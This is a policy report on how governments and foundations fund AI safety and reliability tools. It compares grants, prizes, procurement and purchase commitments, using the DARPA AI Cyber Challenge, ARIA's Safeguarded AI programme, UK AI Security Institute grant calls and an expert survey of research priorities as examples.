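| What is new, and why should it work? | We train the mark into the weights, so that removing it makes the model write worse |
| Who cares? | Newsrooms and online platforms, though none has asked for it yet |
| What are the risks? | Retraining may erase the mark, and the detector may accuse innocent writers |
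| How much will it cost? | £3 million |
| How long will it take? | Three years |
| What are the mid-term and final exams? | At 18 months, a rival team retrains the model and tries to erase the mark. At the end, a platform uses the detector for three months without our help |

The project's risk lies in the third answer, because nobody on the team knows whether removing the mark would damage the model's writing. The mid-term exam tests this. If the rival team erases the mark in an afternoon, DARPA can stop the programme with about half the money unspent. The three philanthropic tests have no such checkpoint, so a foundation that overestimates tractability at the start may not find out until the grant ends.

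A funder can also use the last question to ask for a deployable tool. A team that sets its own final exam may choose accuracy on a collection of texts it made itself, which will produce a paper. The platform trial is harder to pass, and the team would have to find a platform before starting. But none of the eight questions covers who will maintain the detector after the third year. They also don't compare programmes, so a team can answer all eight well while working on a minor problem.

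### An expert survey of 105 research areas

Funders can also ask specialists to score research areas. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided research on the reliability and security of AI into 105 areas in 20 categories. They invited 515 researchers, mainly people whose papers they had picked as good examples of work in each area, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Each respondent chose one or more categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them.

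The ratings measured agreement with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement on importance was that solving the area's main problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage. The statement on tractability was that about $10 million of additional, targeted funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied each area's two average ratings, for a maximum score of 25. They dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either statement and ranked the other 76.

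Neglectedness has no score of its own, but the tractability statement covers part of it. That statement is about how much a fixed sum would add, and $10 million adds more in a field with almost no funding than in one that already has $1 billion. It therefore combines the second and third fractions in the formula above.

The top five areas were:

- forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow (21.25)
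- tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (20.22)
- tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion (20.19)
- oversight and monitoring of AI agents (19.70)
- tests of hacking ability (19.13)

The bottom three were all theory about why neural networks learn as they do. Analysis of optimisation and "loss landscapes" scored lowest, at 4.67.

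Small changes in the ratings could alter these positions. The top area had only three ratings for importance, all 5s. If one of them had been a 3, the area's score would have fallen to 18.4 and it would have come sixth. Agent monitoring had nine ratings on each scale, and they agreed unusually closely, so its fourth place is better supported than the top area's first place.

The four kinds of tool did poorly or dropped out of the ranking:

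| Tool | Area that included it | Importance | Tractability | Score | Rank of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and content attribution | Detecting and attributing the output of language models | too few ratings | too few ratings | none | none |
| Auditing | Auditing mechanisms | too few ratings | too few ratings | none | none |
| Auditing | Transparency, including documentation and some auditing tools | 4.13 | 3.63 | 14.95 | 29 |
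| Training-data attribution | Data auditing, filtering and human feedback in early training | 4.00 | 3.50 | 14.00 | 38 |
| Unlearning | Targeted changes to a model's behaviour | 3.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 67 |

Some research areas have no score because too few experts rated them. These include every area under fairness, ethics and privacy, and all four under accountability, which covered watermarking and auditing mechanisms. The researchers invited 45 more specialists in under-represented categories in February 2025, but these areas still had too few ratings. A funder who looks only at the ranking could easily and wrongly conclude that experts had considered watermarking and rejected it.

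The threshold for severe harm also puts some of these tools at a disadvantage. The FBI counted less than $1 billion in losses from AI-related fraud in 2025, well below the $10 billion threshold, and fake sexual images can ruin many lives without killing 100 people. A respondent could think watermarks are valuable against both and still disagree with the statement on importance. Auditing is in a better position than the table suggests, because outside auditors need good tests, and tests of dangerous abilities took three of the top five places.

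Unlearning's rating is harder to discount, although the four or five people who gave it were rating an area that also included other ways of refining a model's answers. A neighbouring area, which aims to stop models from learning harmful tasks, averaged 2.8 for tractability, but its five raters disagreed sharply. Scores of 1, 1, 4, 4 and 4, for example, would give the same average and variance. A funder might pay for a small experiment to settle that disagreement, but would have little reason to if all five scores were near 3.

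The results also depend on who was surveyed. Of the 43 respondents who gave details about themselves, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science, and only one was primarily affiliated with a government. They were well placed to judge whether a method could improve in two years, but probably less able to judge whether a court or a newsroom would use it. Of all 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales. This is weak evidence that the money would be well spent, since researchers were rating fields in which they or their colleagues might receive funding. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favoured their own work.

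### How the weights change the order

Multiplying the two averages gives importance and tractability equal weight. A funder who worries mostly about the worst outcomes might count importance more heavily, for example by squaring it, and this can change the ranking. In the survey, better tests of which values a language model has scored 3.75 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, while stricter control over who can reach a model's weights scored 4.75 and 2.75. The tests rank higher when the two averages are multiplied (15.9 to 13.1), but stricter control ranks higher when importance is squared first (62.0 to 59.8).

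With equal weights, the tests of values win:

$$3.75 \times 4.25 = 15.94 \qquad 4.75 \times 2.75 = 13.06$$

With importance squared, access control wins:

$$3.75^2 \times 4.25 = 59.8 \qquad 4.75^2 \times 2.75 = 62.0$$

The order changes once the exponent on importance passes about 1.84, so two funders can defend opposite choices from the same survey answers by weighting importance differently. Squaring importance only moves unlearning from 67th to 66th.

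The two-year, $10 million test can miss important problems that need larger programmes, such as access control. Survey respondents gave access control one of the highest importance scores but doubted that this sum would achieve much. The same was true of several other security problems, including protecting hardware and software supply chains. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes of two to five years for such problems, which governments can afford more easily than most foundations. The test also requires only measurable progress, so a new unlearning method that beats the old ones on a standard set of questions would pass even if no developer ever used it.

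### What companies and universities publish

A funder can look at what researchers already work on instead of asking them what matters. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. An OpenAI model helped identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories.

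The researchers divided credit for joint papers by authorship to avoid counting them several times. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, they credited the company with half the paper and half its citations. By this measure, the universities produced 3,578 papers on generative AI and the companies produced 1,527, but company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. Company safety research focused increasingly on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities did most of the work on bias and ethics.

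The researchers then searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas where AI products already cause trouble, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' matched. Universities had 53 papers on misinformation, and companies had eight. Universities had 15 on model documentation, audits and testing standards, and companies had seven. Universities had three in the copyright group, which included content and data attribution, and companies had two.

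Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and the view that the main danger lies in the model itself rather than the product around it. The first explanation is plausible, because a company that publishes evidence of harm from its own chatbot helps people who want to sue it. But the universities have no chatbot to protect, and they did only slightly better. The study's other explanation, that outsiders can't see the logs of deployed systems, fits the universities better. It also matters more to a funder, because a grant to study how people misuse a chatbot won't achieve much if the company refuses to share its records. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved outsiders access to such data, with legal protection for both the outsiders and the companies.

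### What paper counts miss

The search terms probably missed much of the work on the four kinds of tool. The published list includes "content attribution", "data attribution" and C2PA, a standard for provenance metadata, but not "watermark", "deepfake" or "unlearning". A paper on removing a watermark from a picture would count only if its title or abstract used one of the listed words. The first filter also looked for terms such as "language model" and "generative model", so it could miss a paper that mentioned only image synthesis. The figures of three and two are therefore very weak evidence of how neglected watermarking is.

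The choice of institutions causes another gap. The six universities are all in the United States, and they don't include the University of Maryland, where researchers developed one of the best-known text watermarks. A funder in Britain or India would want to know what researchers in its own country are doing before calling a subject neglected.

Companies also do a lot of work they never publish. An engineer who keeps Google's SynthID detector working, for example, may publish nothing. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, which describe developers' tests and safeguards for a model. They also noticed that published research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be withholding results for competitive reasons. Some research that appears to be missing may therefore have been done but kept secret.

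A foundation could also make the opposite mistake of passing over a subject that has hundreds of papers but no tool that anyone outside a laboratory can run. If it measured neglectedness by papers alone, it would reject such a subject even though the missing step was a trial with an outside user. It would learn more by counting papers, maintained software and outside users separately.

### How politics sets the topics

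Governments also choose topics for reasons that no scoring system covers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments list research gaps as official priorities, because this encourages companies, universities and charities to invest in them. Dropping a topic from the list may discourage that investment.

When Britain launched AISI in November 2023, its stated aim, according to eWeek, was to explore every risk from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. The first call for grants, in May 2024, was meant to widen its work further. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* gave the example of a project to curb fake images and misinformation on the platforms that spread them, instead of in the models that generate them. That example came close to asking for proposals from people who build detectors.

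Britain changed government that July, but the topics at first stayed much the same. When applications opened in October, the government still named deepfakes and misinformation, and hoped that projects would lead to "long-term tools". But the reason for funding them had changed. The new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said his focus was on speeding up AI adoption, and presented the grants as a way to build the public trust that adoption would need.

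On 14 February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, which would, among other tasks, look for ways to stop people using AI to make images of child abuse.

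Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, and that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He added that the institute would still study dangers from the models as well as from people who misuse them.

The wording of the institute's grant calls changed, though the focus of its tests of AI models may not have. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In March the UK government announced the Challenge Fund without mentioning deepfakes or misinformation. According to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches challenge fund*, the fund's guide gave four priorities: safeguards against misuse, methods for controlling AI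 systems, alignment, and the resilience of infrastructure. The Alignment Project, which opened in July, was narrower still. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* limits it to ways to reduce risks from misaligned AI systems. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* lists cryptography, computational complexity and cognitive science among the suggested topics.

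Part of this difference may come from how the programmes were designed, since an alignment fund would be unlikely to cover deepfake detectors whoever was minister. AISI also went ahead with the 20 systemic grants it had advertised under its old name. Even so, a team whose detector fitted the October 2024 call had no obvious place in the next two calls.

Such a team could try describing the same tool differently. A detector of cloned voices can be a defence against political misinformation or fraud, but only fraud fits the new remit. Unlearning needs less adjustment, because removing knowledge of dangerous viruses from a model was already a security project. Changing the description does little harm if the users stay the same. But if the team redesigns the detector for bank fraud, it may work badly on a politician's edited speech, and voters can't buy a better detector.

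The government still justifies its funding on security grounds. When it promised AISI another £120 million in October 2026, it cited "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", The Straits Times reported. The same package included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Ministers could point to that danger more easily than to a gradual loss of trust in photographs.

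The United States made a similar turn. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its AI Action Plan, published the next month, the White House told DARPA to lead a programme on understanding how models work inside, keeping them under control and making them harder to attack. It also called for removing references to misinformation from the government's main guide to managing AI risks, but proposed a standard test for deepfake detectors used on evidence in court. The plan is more than a year old and had no budget of its own, so it is better evidence of the administration's preferences in 2025 than of what agencies fund today.

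## What does each form of funding reward?

A funder can pay a team to attempt the work, as with a research grant, or pay only when somebody succeeds, as with a prize. Economists call these push and pull funding. The choice determines who loses money if the project fails. It also affects what the team builds, because a team that owes its funder a final report has less reason to write a usable manual than one that has to satisfy a customer.

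### Five ways to pay

The table compares five forms of funding. Steering means changing the work after it has started.

| Form | Who bears the cost of failure | What the money rewards | How the funder can steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The funder | Doing the proposed work and reporting on it | Mostly by suspending or ending the grant |
| ARPA-style programme | The funder, up to the next milestone | Passing the milestone | The director can stop, expand or redirect a team's work |
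| Prize | The teams | The best score under published rules | By changing the rules between rounds |
| Procurement of research | Buyer and supplier, in shares that depend on the payment terms | A working demonstration for a particular customer | By deciding after each stage whether to order more |
| Advance market commitment | The supplier | A product that meets a standard fixed in advance | Hardly at all, because the promise is binding |

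A grant pays for the promised work even if the result is negative, such as a finding that a new watermark doesn't survive a screenshot. That makes grants suitable for questions nobody knows how to answer. But the grant holder has little reason to abandon a failing method early, since stopping would end the team's salaries. In an ARPA-style programme, such as those DARPA ran on detecting manipulated media, the director can decide to drop the method.

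A funder offering a prize doesn't need to know which team or method is best, but it has to write the scoring rules before seeing any results. Teams will build whatever scores well, even where the rules are badly drafted. Research procurement involves a user from the start. A company with a hospital contract has to make its tool run on the hospital's computers, though the result may not suit anyone else. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a future product if it meets a stated standard. The supplier finances the development, and the funder pays nothing until a qualifying product exists.

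### When does a team go ahead?

Suppose a team wants to build a detector of cloned politicians' voices for newspapers. Development would cost £2 million and has a 40% chance of success. If the detector works, the team expects to make £3 million from selling it, after the cost of serving customers. That gives an average return of £1.2 million on £2 million of spending, so without outside money the team won't start. These figures are invented, but the calculation applies to any such project. The team goes ahead if

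$$G + p(M + V) \geq C$$

where $G$ is a grant paid in advance, $p$ is the chance of success, $M$ is the profit from the market, $V$ is the extra profit from a prize or promised purchase, and $C$ is the development cost.

A grant of £800,000 closes the gap, and so does a £2 million prize that the team has a 40% chance of winning. The funder could also promise to buy 1,000 licences at £3,000 each for small newspapers that would otherwise go without. If each licence costs the team £1,000 to support, the team would net £2 million, the same as the prize.

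| Offer | Funder pays if the detector works | Funder pays if it fails | Average cost to the funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant for the shortfall | £0.8m | £0.8m | £0.8m |
| Prize | £2m | nothing | £0.8m |
| Promised purchase of 1,000 licences | £3m | nothing | £1.2m |
| Grant for the full cost | £2m | £2m | £2m |

The prize costs the same on average as the smaller grant. The promised purchase costs £400,000 more, but 1,000 small newspapers get a supported detector. The last row is closest to a university's situation. A university group usually doesn't have £1.2 million of its own to add or plan to sell anything, so the grant has to cover everything, and the funder pays an average of £5 million for each working detector.

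Prizes become more expensive when teams have to raise the money first. If investors want a 15% annual return and development takes two years, they will expect £2.65 million back for their £2 million. The prize then has to rise to £3.6 million, which costs the funder £1.4 million on average. The grant has to rise only to £1.1 million, because the team needs less from investors.

A prize protects the funder from teams that exaggerate their chances. A team that privately believes it has a 10% chance of success will still accept a grant that covers its full costs. It won't spend £2 million competing for a £2 million prize that it has only a 10% chance of winning.

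A prize can also attract several teams, which makes success more likely but costs much more. Four equally good teams working independently would have an 87% chance of producing at least one working detector. But if only one team can win the prize and the market, each has a 22% chance of winning. The prize would then have to be about £6.2 million before all four would enter, so the funder indirectly pays for the losing teams' work.

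Some tools have no market. A detector built for people whose faces appear in fake sexual images might earn nothing, in which case the team would need a full grant of £2 million or a prize of £5 million. Neither would give the team a reason to answer users' questions afterwards, but a promise to buy the tool could, if the price included support.

### Safeguarded AI, a programme that changed course

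Full grants cost less when a director can stop a project halfway. Suppose the first £1 million of work on the voice detector shows whether the method could work, and half of such projects fail at that point. A director who stops those projects spends an average of £1.5 million per project instead of £2 million, without losing any detector that would have worked. The saving depends on the director recognising failure and being willing to stop the project.

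ARIA, the British research agency, used this power on a large scale in its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) describes the original £59 million plan to build a "gatekeeper" that checks what other AI systems propose to do. For an electricity grid, for example, engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise list of what must never happen. A powerful AI system, kept in a secure environment, would design a controller. The gatekeeper would then look for a proof that the controller would never cause anything on the list, or at least for an upper limit on the probability that it would.

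The programme had three technical areas. The first was open-source tools for writing the models and safety requirements. The second was the machine learning needed to produce the models, controllers and proofs. The third was applications in fields such as energy, transport and health care, with working products or real pilots due by the end of 2027.

ARIA planned to give all £18 million of the main machine learning funding to a single non-profit organisation. It first offered a total of £1 million for up to five teams, each of one or two people, to prepare full proposals over three and a half months. ARIA opened the competition for the large award on 25 June 2025, with a deadline of 1 October. It had reserved the right to fund nobody, and had told applicants to predict how much their results would improve because of their own work and how much because AI was improving anyway.

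ARIA cancelled the £18 million award because its programme director, David Dalrymple, came to think that general-purpose AI models would soon do much of what the team was supposed to develop. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Close to the application deadline, he told colleagues that he would probably choose no one. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed that they should.

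If Dalrymple's forecast was right, this was a good decision, because the £18 million would have paid for something that AI companies were about to produce anyway. There is no way to know what the team would have added with that money. The evidence he published is weaker than the decision called for. He cited measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI models can complete, which show rapid progress in software work. They are less convincing evidence that AI would soon be good at building reliable mathematical models of a power grid.

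The cancellation also meant that anyone who had prepared a proposal without a first-phase grant had done so for nothing. ARIA lost its planned maintainer for the toolkit's code, because it had expected the winning organisation to take over that work in autumn 2027.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency then dropped a planned second call for applications in physical systems and moved its focus to cybersecurity, while letting existing projects finish. One of those projects, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and was developing tools with industrial partners. Safety research often lacks this kind of contact with users. ARIA said it was considering extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress.

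ARIA updated the programme's plan in May 2026, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser, with his colleague Nora Ammann as director. ARIA kept the toolkit but widened its purpose. It now wants AI agents to use the toolkit to write software that comes with a proof of correctness, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall. This work could protect water systems and hospitals from hackers who use AI, but it does less for the original problem, checking whether an AI system's own plans are safe. A funder that can redirect a programme this freely may leave its original problem without money.

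The current terms are much tighter than those of the £18 million award would have been. In a later version of *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA invites applications at any time and reviews them every quarter. Funded teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks each system they build, so the teams don't choose their own test. The short cycles let ARIA end a weak project after spending little, but some research takes longer than eight weeks to show any result.

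### A prize for finding and fixing software flaws

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge offered prizes for AI systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and banks, hospitals and utilities depend on it. The competition is one of the best examples of a government using a prize to get working AI security tools, although the systems it produced are not attribution or auditing tools.

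The organisers planted flaws in copies of real programs. Each system had to find a flaw, prove it with an input that made the program misbehave, and write a patch that fixed it without breaking anything else. Forty-two teams competed in a semifinal in August 2024, and seven reached the final a year later (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). In the final, the systems ran for about 143 hours without human help.

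The competition's scoring favoured what software maintainers need. A patch earned up to six points and a proof of a flaw up to two. Last-minute submissions earned half the points. Teams could earn up to seven more for correctly linking the findings about one flaw, but lost points for linking them wrongly. In the semifinal, a patch had counted only if the same team had found the flaw. The organisers changed this for the final and tested patches against flaws found by any team, so that a system that was good at repairing flaws but bad at finding them could still score. Three unscored practice rounds let the teams and the organisers fix problems before the prize money was at stake.

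DARPA (2024) put the total prizes at $29.5 million. The winner, Team Atlanta, received $4 million, the security company Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. Before the final, each of the seven finalists received $2 million to develop its system, according to Trail of Bits (2025). The competition therefore paid $14 million for reaching the final and $8.5 million for doing well in it. The $2 million was a prize for the semifinal result, but it worked like a grant for the second year and reduced teams' need to find investors.

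DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, which is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those found. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted; DARPA counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues counted 25. DARPA gave the average cost of a task as $152, which covers running the systems but not the years of engineering or the prizes.

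However, some of the tasks were fairly easy. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fuzzing software, which feeds a program many unusual inputs until something breaks, could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws. A general coding assistant could patch 33 when given proof of the flaw. The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, but Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Several advanced systems broke down or failed to submit their work, while Team Atlanta's kept scoring to the end. The prize rewarded reliability as well as cleverness, which is encouraging for a funder that wants deployable tools.

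The penalty for mistakes was weaker. A team whose submissions were half wrong lost only about 6% of its score on that task. Only 31.7% of Theori's patches were correct, mainly because it submitted bursts of bad ones on one or two tasks, and it still won $1.5 million. A volunteer who had to read all those patches would have penalised it more. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shut down their bug bounty, a standing prize for reports of flaws, after AI-written submissions overwhelmed them. Anyone who offers money for results has to check the entries, and AI has made entries very easy to produce.

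### What happened to the code

DARPA made open-source release a condition of competing in the final and accepting a prize, so all seven systems reached the second stage of use, public code, but few outsiders could use it at first. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined all seven and described them as "largely unusable outside their original teams" more than half a year after the final. The teams had built their systems for the competition's cloud computers, which the organisers had since shut down. Team Atlanta's system also needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage.

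That judgement was a little harsh, since Chin and colleagues' own comparison shows that three teams had released versions for a single machine and a fourth had published a guide to running its system locally. When they presented the work in August 2026, they had changed "all seven" to "the majority". As a solution, they offered OSS-CRS, a free framework that lets people run the systems on their own computers and cap what they spend on AI models. They moved Team Atlanta's system to it and found ten previously unknown flaws in eight projects.

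The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, adopted the framework in April 2026 (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). Later results are better. *Hack to the Future* (Woeste) reports that the team behind FuzzingBrain, another finalist, found 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers confirmed 43 of them and had fixed 36. Team Atlanta found 25 flaws in 16 projects, and maintainers had fixed nine of those flaws.

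Software maintainers have clearly benefited, but in these examples the original teams ran the tools and the maintainers received the reports. By this report's definitions, that is closer to a trial with an outside user than to routine use. Wrong patches are one reason for maintainers to be careful. According to Diecks, the framework's developers checked 630 AI-written patches by hand and found that 20% to 40% were wrong even though they had passed every automatic test.

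DARPA and its partner, the health research agency ARPA-H, had expected adoption to need more money. They added $1.4 million for integrating the systems into software that critical infrastructure relies on, and The Record reported that teams would have to show they had done so before being paid. The addition was sensible but amounted to less than 5% of the original prize money. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future competitions add a category for systems that run on limited computing power and plan adoption with open-source projects from the start. A rule that every system must run on one ordinary server would have been easy for DARPA to add and might have saved others months of work.

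A similar prize would be harder to run for most safety tools, because their results are harder to check than those of a software contest, where planted flaws have known answers and crashes are easy to confirm. To score voice detectors fairly, organisers would need recordings from cloning models the teams had never seen. For unlearning, they would have to pay skilled attackers to try to recover the deleted knowledge, and even a failed attack wouldn't prove the knowledge was gone.

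### The government as first customer

On 31 August 2026, the British government opened the first competitions under a scheme to buy research and development from AI companies. Its *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* describes the scheme as support for "demonstrator-stage" technology, meaning products that are past early research but still need testing in real use. The missing second phase of AISI's systemic grants might have paid for this stage of work.

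The terms suit small companies. The government will pay upfront where appropriate, whereas DSIT usually pays its grants in arrears. Companies keep the intellectual property they create and can sell the results elsewhere. Sovereign AI, the government unit that runs the scheme, expects contracts to range from £250,000 to £10 million, with most worth £1 million to £3 million. The £100 million would pay for 50 contracts at £2 million each. A typical contract would be about ten times the size of an AISI systemic grant.

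One of the first four competitions, run with the National Cyber Security Centre, is on the security of AI agents. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* calls for a way to help an organisation's head of security judge the risks of a specific agent in a specific setting, ideally automatically. A hospital might use this to decide whether an agent may read and reply to patients' emails. Companies can also propose monitoring and controls that make agents safer to use. The other three competitions are on health service productivity, defence and efficient computing, not safety tools. More topics will follow, so agent security may receive only a modest share of the funding.

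The scheme gives suppliers a stronger incentive than a research grant to make something usable, because government departments help assess applications and work with the winners. In the agent competition, though, the partner is the Centre, which is not the main user, and its specialists may be happy with a tool that confuses a hospital's security chief. A funder could reduce this risk by requiring a trial at two or three ordinary organisations before the final payment.

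Only start-ups and small or medium-sized companies registered in Britain can apply, so a university group with a good auditing tool would have to form a company or find one to apply with. The contracts cover development and testing, with no announced commitment to buy the finished product, so a company could build a working tool and then find that no department has a budget for it.

DARPA's open-source rule let anyone copy the code, but its main prizes did not pay anyone to keep it working. The British competitions let companies keep their intellectual property, which gives a company that hopes to sell its tool a reason to fix bugs and answer customers. However, the company can charge more than charities can afford, and the tool may disappear if the company fails. Sovereign AI prefers solutions that support wide adoption, such as those built on open-source frameworks, which may reduce both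 problems. The competitions opened only in late summer, so it is too early to know how this will work.

### Promising to buy what does not exist yet

Britain has also planned an advance market commitment for AI, but for chips. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) set aside £150 million to buy new, high-performance chips for running AI models, up from the £100 million announced earlier. The government planned to award the commitment that summer and to spend another £250 million on specialised hardware later. The chips would go into a £750 million public supercomputer.

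The two British schemes differ in who loses money if development fails. Under the procurement scheme, the government can pay a company before its demonstrator works, and loses that money if the demonstrator fails. A pure commitment to buy chips leaves that loss with the chipmaker and its investors, though the chipmaker can use the promised order to raise money. The chip commitment is therefore better suited to companies that can already attract capital. Fractile, one of the companies in the plan, had just raised £165 million, more than the whole commitment.

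There does not seem to be an advance market commitment for any of the four kinds of safety tool. Such a commitment is much easier to make for chips, because the government needs them for its own supercomputer, engineers can measure their speed and power consumption, and a chip that passes the test on delivery will still perform as well next year. A voice detector that passes in January may no longer work by June, but a funder that promised to pay for the January standard would still have to buy it.

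The promise could cover a service instead. For example, a government could commit to paying £300,000 a quarter for three years for a detector that police laboratories can run themselves, provided it passes a new test each quarter on voices from recently released models. This would give the supplier a reason to keep updating the detector. Britain's framework for testing deepfake detectors could provide the test, if the testers got new recordings fast enough. Three years of payments would total £3.6 million, about as much as two typical contracts under the procurement scheme.

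Such a promise works only if suppliers believe it. A company might spend two years on a detector before its first payment, and a change of minister or policy could leave it with nothing. Research groups that were waiting for AISI's next round of systemic grants have reason to be sceptical of anything less than a contract. But a binding contract would prevent the government from changing its mind as ARIA did. If phone companies started blocking cloned voices themselves, the government would still have to pay for the police detector.

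Unlearning is a harder case, because a government that bought a method would still need developers to apply it. It could pay them, but this would mean subsidising some of the world's richest companies to make their own products safer. Requiring developers to remove dangerous knowledge before release might create the same demand at less public cost, provided someone could test whether the knowledge was gone.

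## Can money change what researchers work on?

A funder can choose a good topic and a sensible form of payment and still achieve very little if the researchers would have done the same work without its money. Additionality is the part of a result that would not have happened without the funding. If a university group spends a £200,000 grant on a watermark detector that its doctoral students were going to build anyway, the grant has at most sped up the work. Economists have measured additionality in medical, energy and defence research. Some grants had large effects, but redirecting scientists was expensive, and the funding calls with the tightest specifications did badly.

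### The £1.55 billion claim

In November 2025 the British government announced Growth Catalyst, a £130 million scheme of grants and advice for technology companies. The government's *Budget backs technology firms to start-up, scale-up and stay in Britain* said the previous programme had turned £156 million of grants into £1.55 billion of follow-on investment. The government's *Chancellor kickstarts Britain's new scale-up surge* called this "a tenfold return".

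Neither announcement names the programme, but it was probably Investor Partnerships, whose totals fit the claim. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, has used that programme since 2017 to give grants to small companies alongside private investors, and it is now part of Growth Catalyst. The table's earliest and latest counts come from UKRI (the latest from *Investor partnerships*), and the middle one comes from the news site BusinessCloud.

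| Count | Grants | Matched investment | Later investment | Matched plus later | Investment per £1 of grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To September 2024 | £139m | £379m | £851m | £1.23bn | £8.80 |
| BusinessCloud's count | £153m | £415m | £1bn | £1.42bn | £9.20 |
| To November 2025 | £168m | £448m | £1.36bn | £1.81bn | £10.80 |

The government's £1.55 billion is more than the later investment in any row but falls between the last two combined totals, so it seems to include the matched investment. UKRI's *Reflecting on a year of investment in innovation and growth* also adds matched and later investment together, attributing £1 billion of private capital to £99 million of grants.

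Innovate UK (2025) told applicants that it would offer a grant only if a partner investor at least matched it, or put in twice as much for projects close to the market. So roughly £420 million of the £1.55 billion probably came with the grants rather than after them. Innovate UK also looked for companies that were "investment ready" and had already made progress with an investor. Many of those companies would presumably have raised money without a grant, though Innovate UK did ask whether the investment would be made anyway before deciding.

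The ratio also rises with time. Between September 2024 and November 2025, total grants grew by £29 million and later investment by £509 million. Much of the new investment probably went to companies with older grants, since companies that survive tend to raise larger sums as they grow. The ratio could therefore rise every year without any improvement in the programme.

To call any of the £1.55 billion an effect of the grants, one would need to know:

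- how much similar companies without a grant raised over the same period
- whether the investors would otherwise have backed other British companies
- how much of the total came from a few very large deals
- whether the companies did research that they would otherwise have skipped or postponed

The most important unknown is how much the companies would have raised without grants. By November 2025 the average company in the programme had received about £400,000 in grants and £4.3 million in investment, or almost £11 of investment for every pound of grant. If similar companies without grants had raised £3.5 million each (an invented figure), the grants would have added about £800,000 per company, or £2 for every pound. It is also wrong to call the investment a "return", because the investors own the shares and the Treasury does not.

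An interim evaluation by the consultants SQW, cited by UKRI, is better evidence than the headline figure. SQW concluded that the pilot had played a fundamental role in enabling or accelerating research too risky for private investors alone. But "enabling or accelerating" covers both projects that would never have happened without the pilot and projects that would have happened without it a year later. The UK government has used comparison groups to evaluate other grants, for example in its *APC Impact Evaluation Technical annex* (2026), which covers funding rounds from 2013 to 2022.

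### Applicants just above and just below the line

Reviewers try to fund the best applicants, so comparing funded applicants with rejected ones doesn't by itself show the effect of the money. Economists often use regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above and just below the funding line. If the budget runs out after the 20th-ranked proposal, the 20th and 21st are probably about equally good, but only the 20th gets the money.

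Suppose a funder supports every proposal that scores at least 70. Among rejected applicants, the share who later find a customer rises steadily from 10% at a score of 60 to 14% just below 70. Just above 70 it is 24%. Better proposals explain the gradual rise, but they can't explain a sudden jump of 10 points, so the jump is the estimated effect of the grant:

$$\tau = \lim_{s \downarrow c} E[Y \mid s] - \lim_{s \uparrow c} E[Y \mid s]$$

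Here $s$ is the score, $c$ is the funding line, and $E[Y \mid s]$ is the average outcome for applicants with that score. The method fails if reviewers can raise a favourite's score above the line. It measures the effect only for borderline applicants, and the best proposals might gain more or less from a grant.

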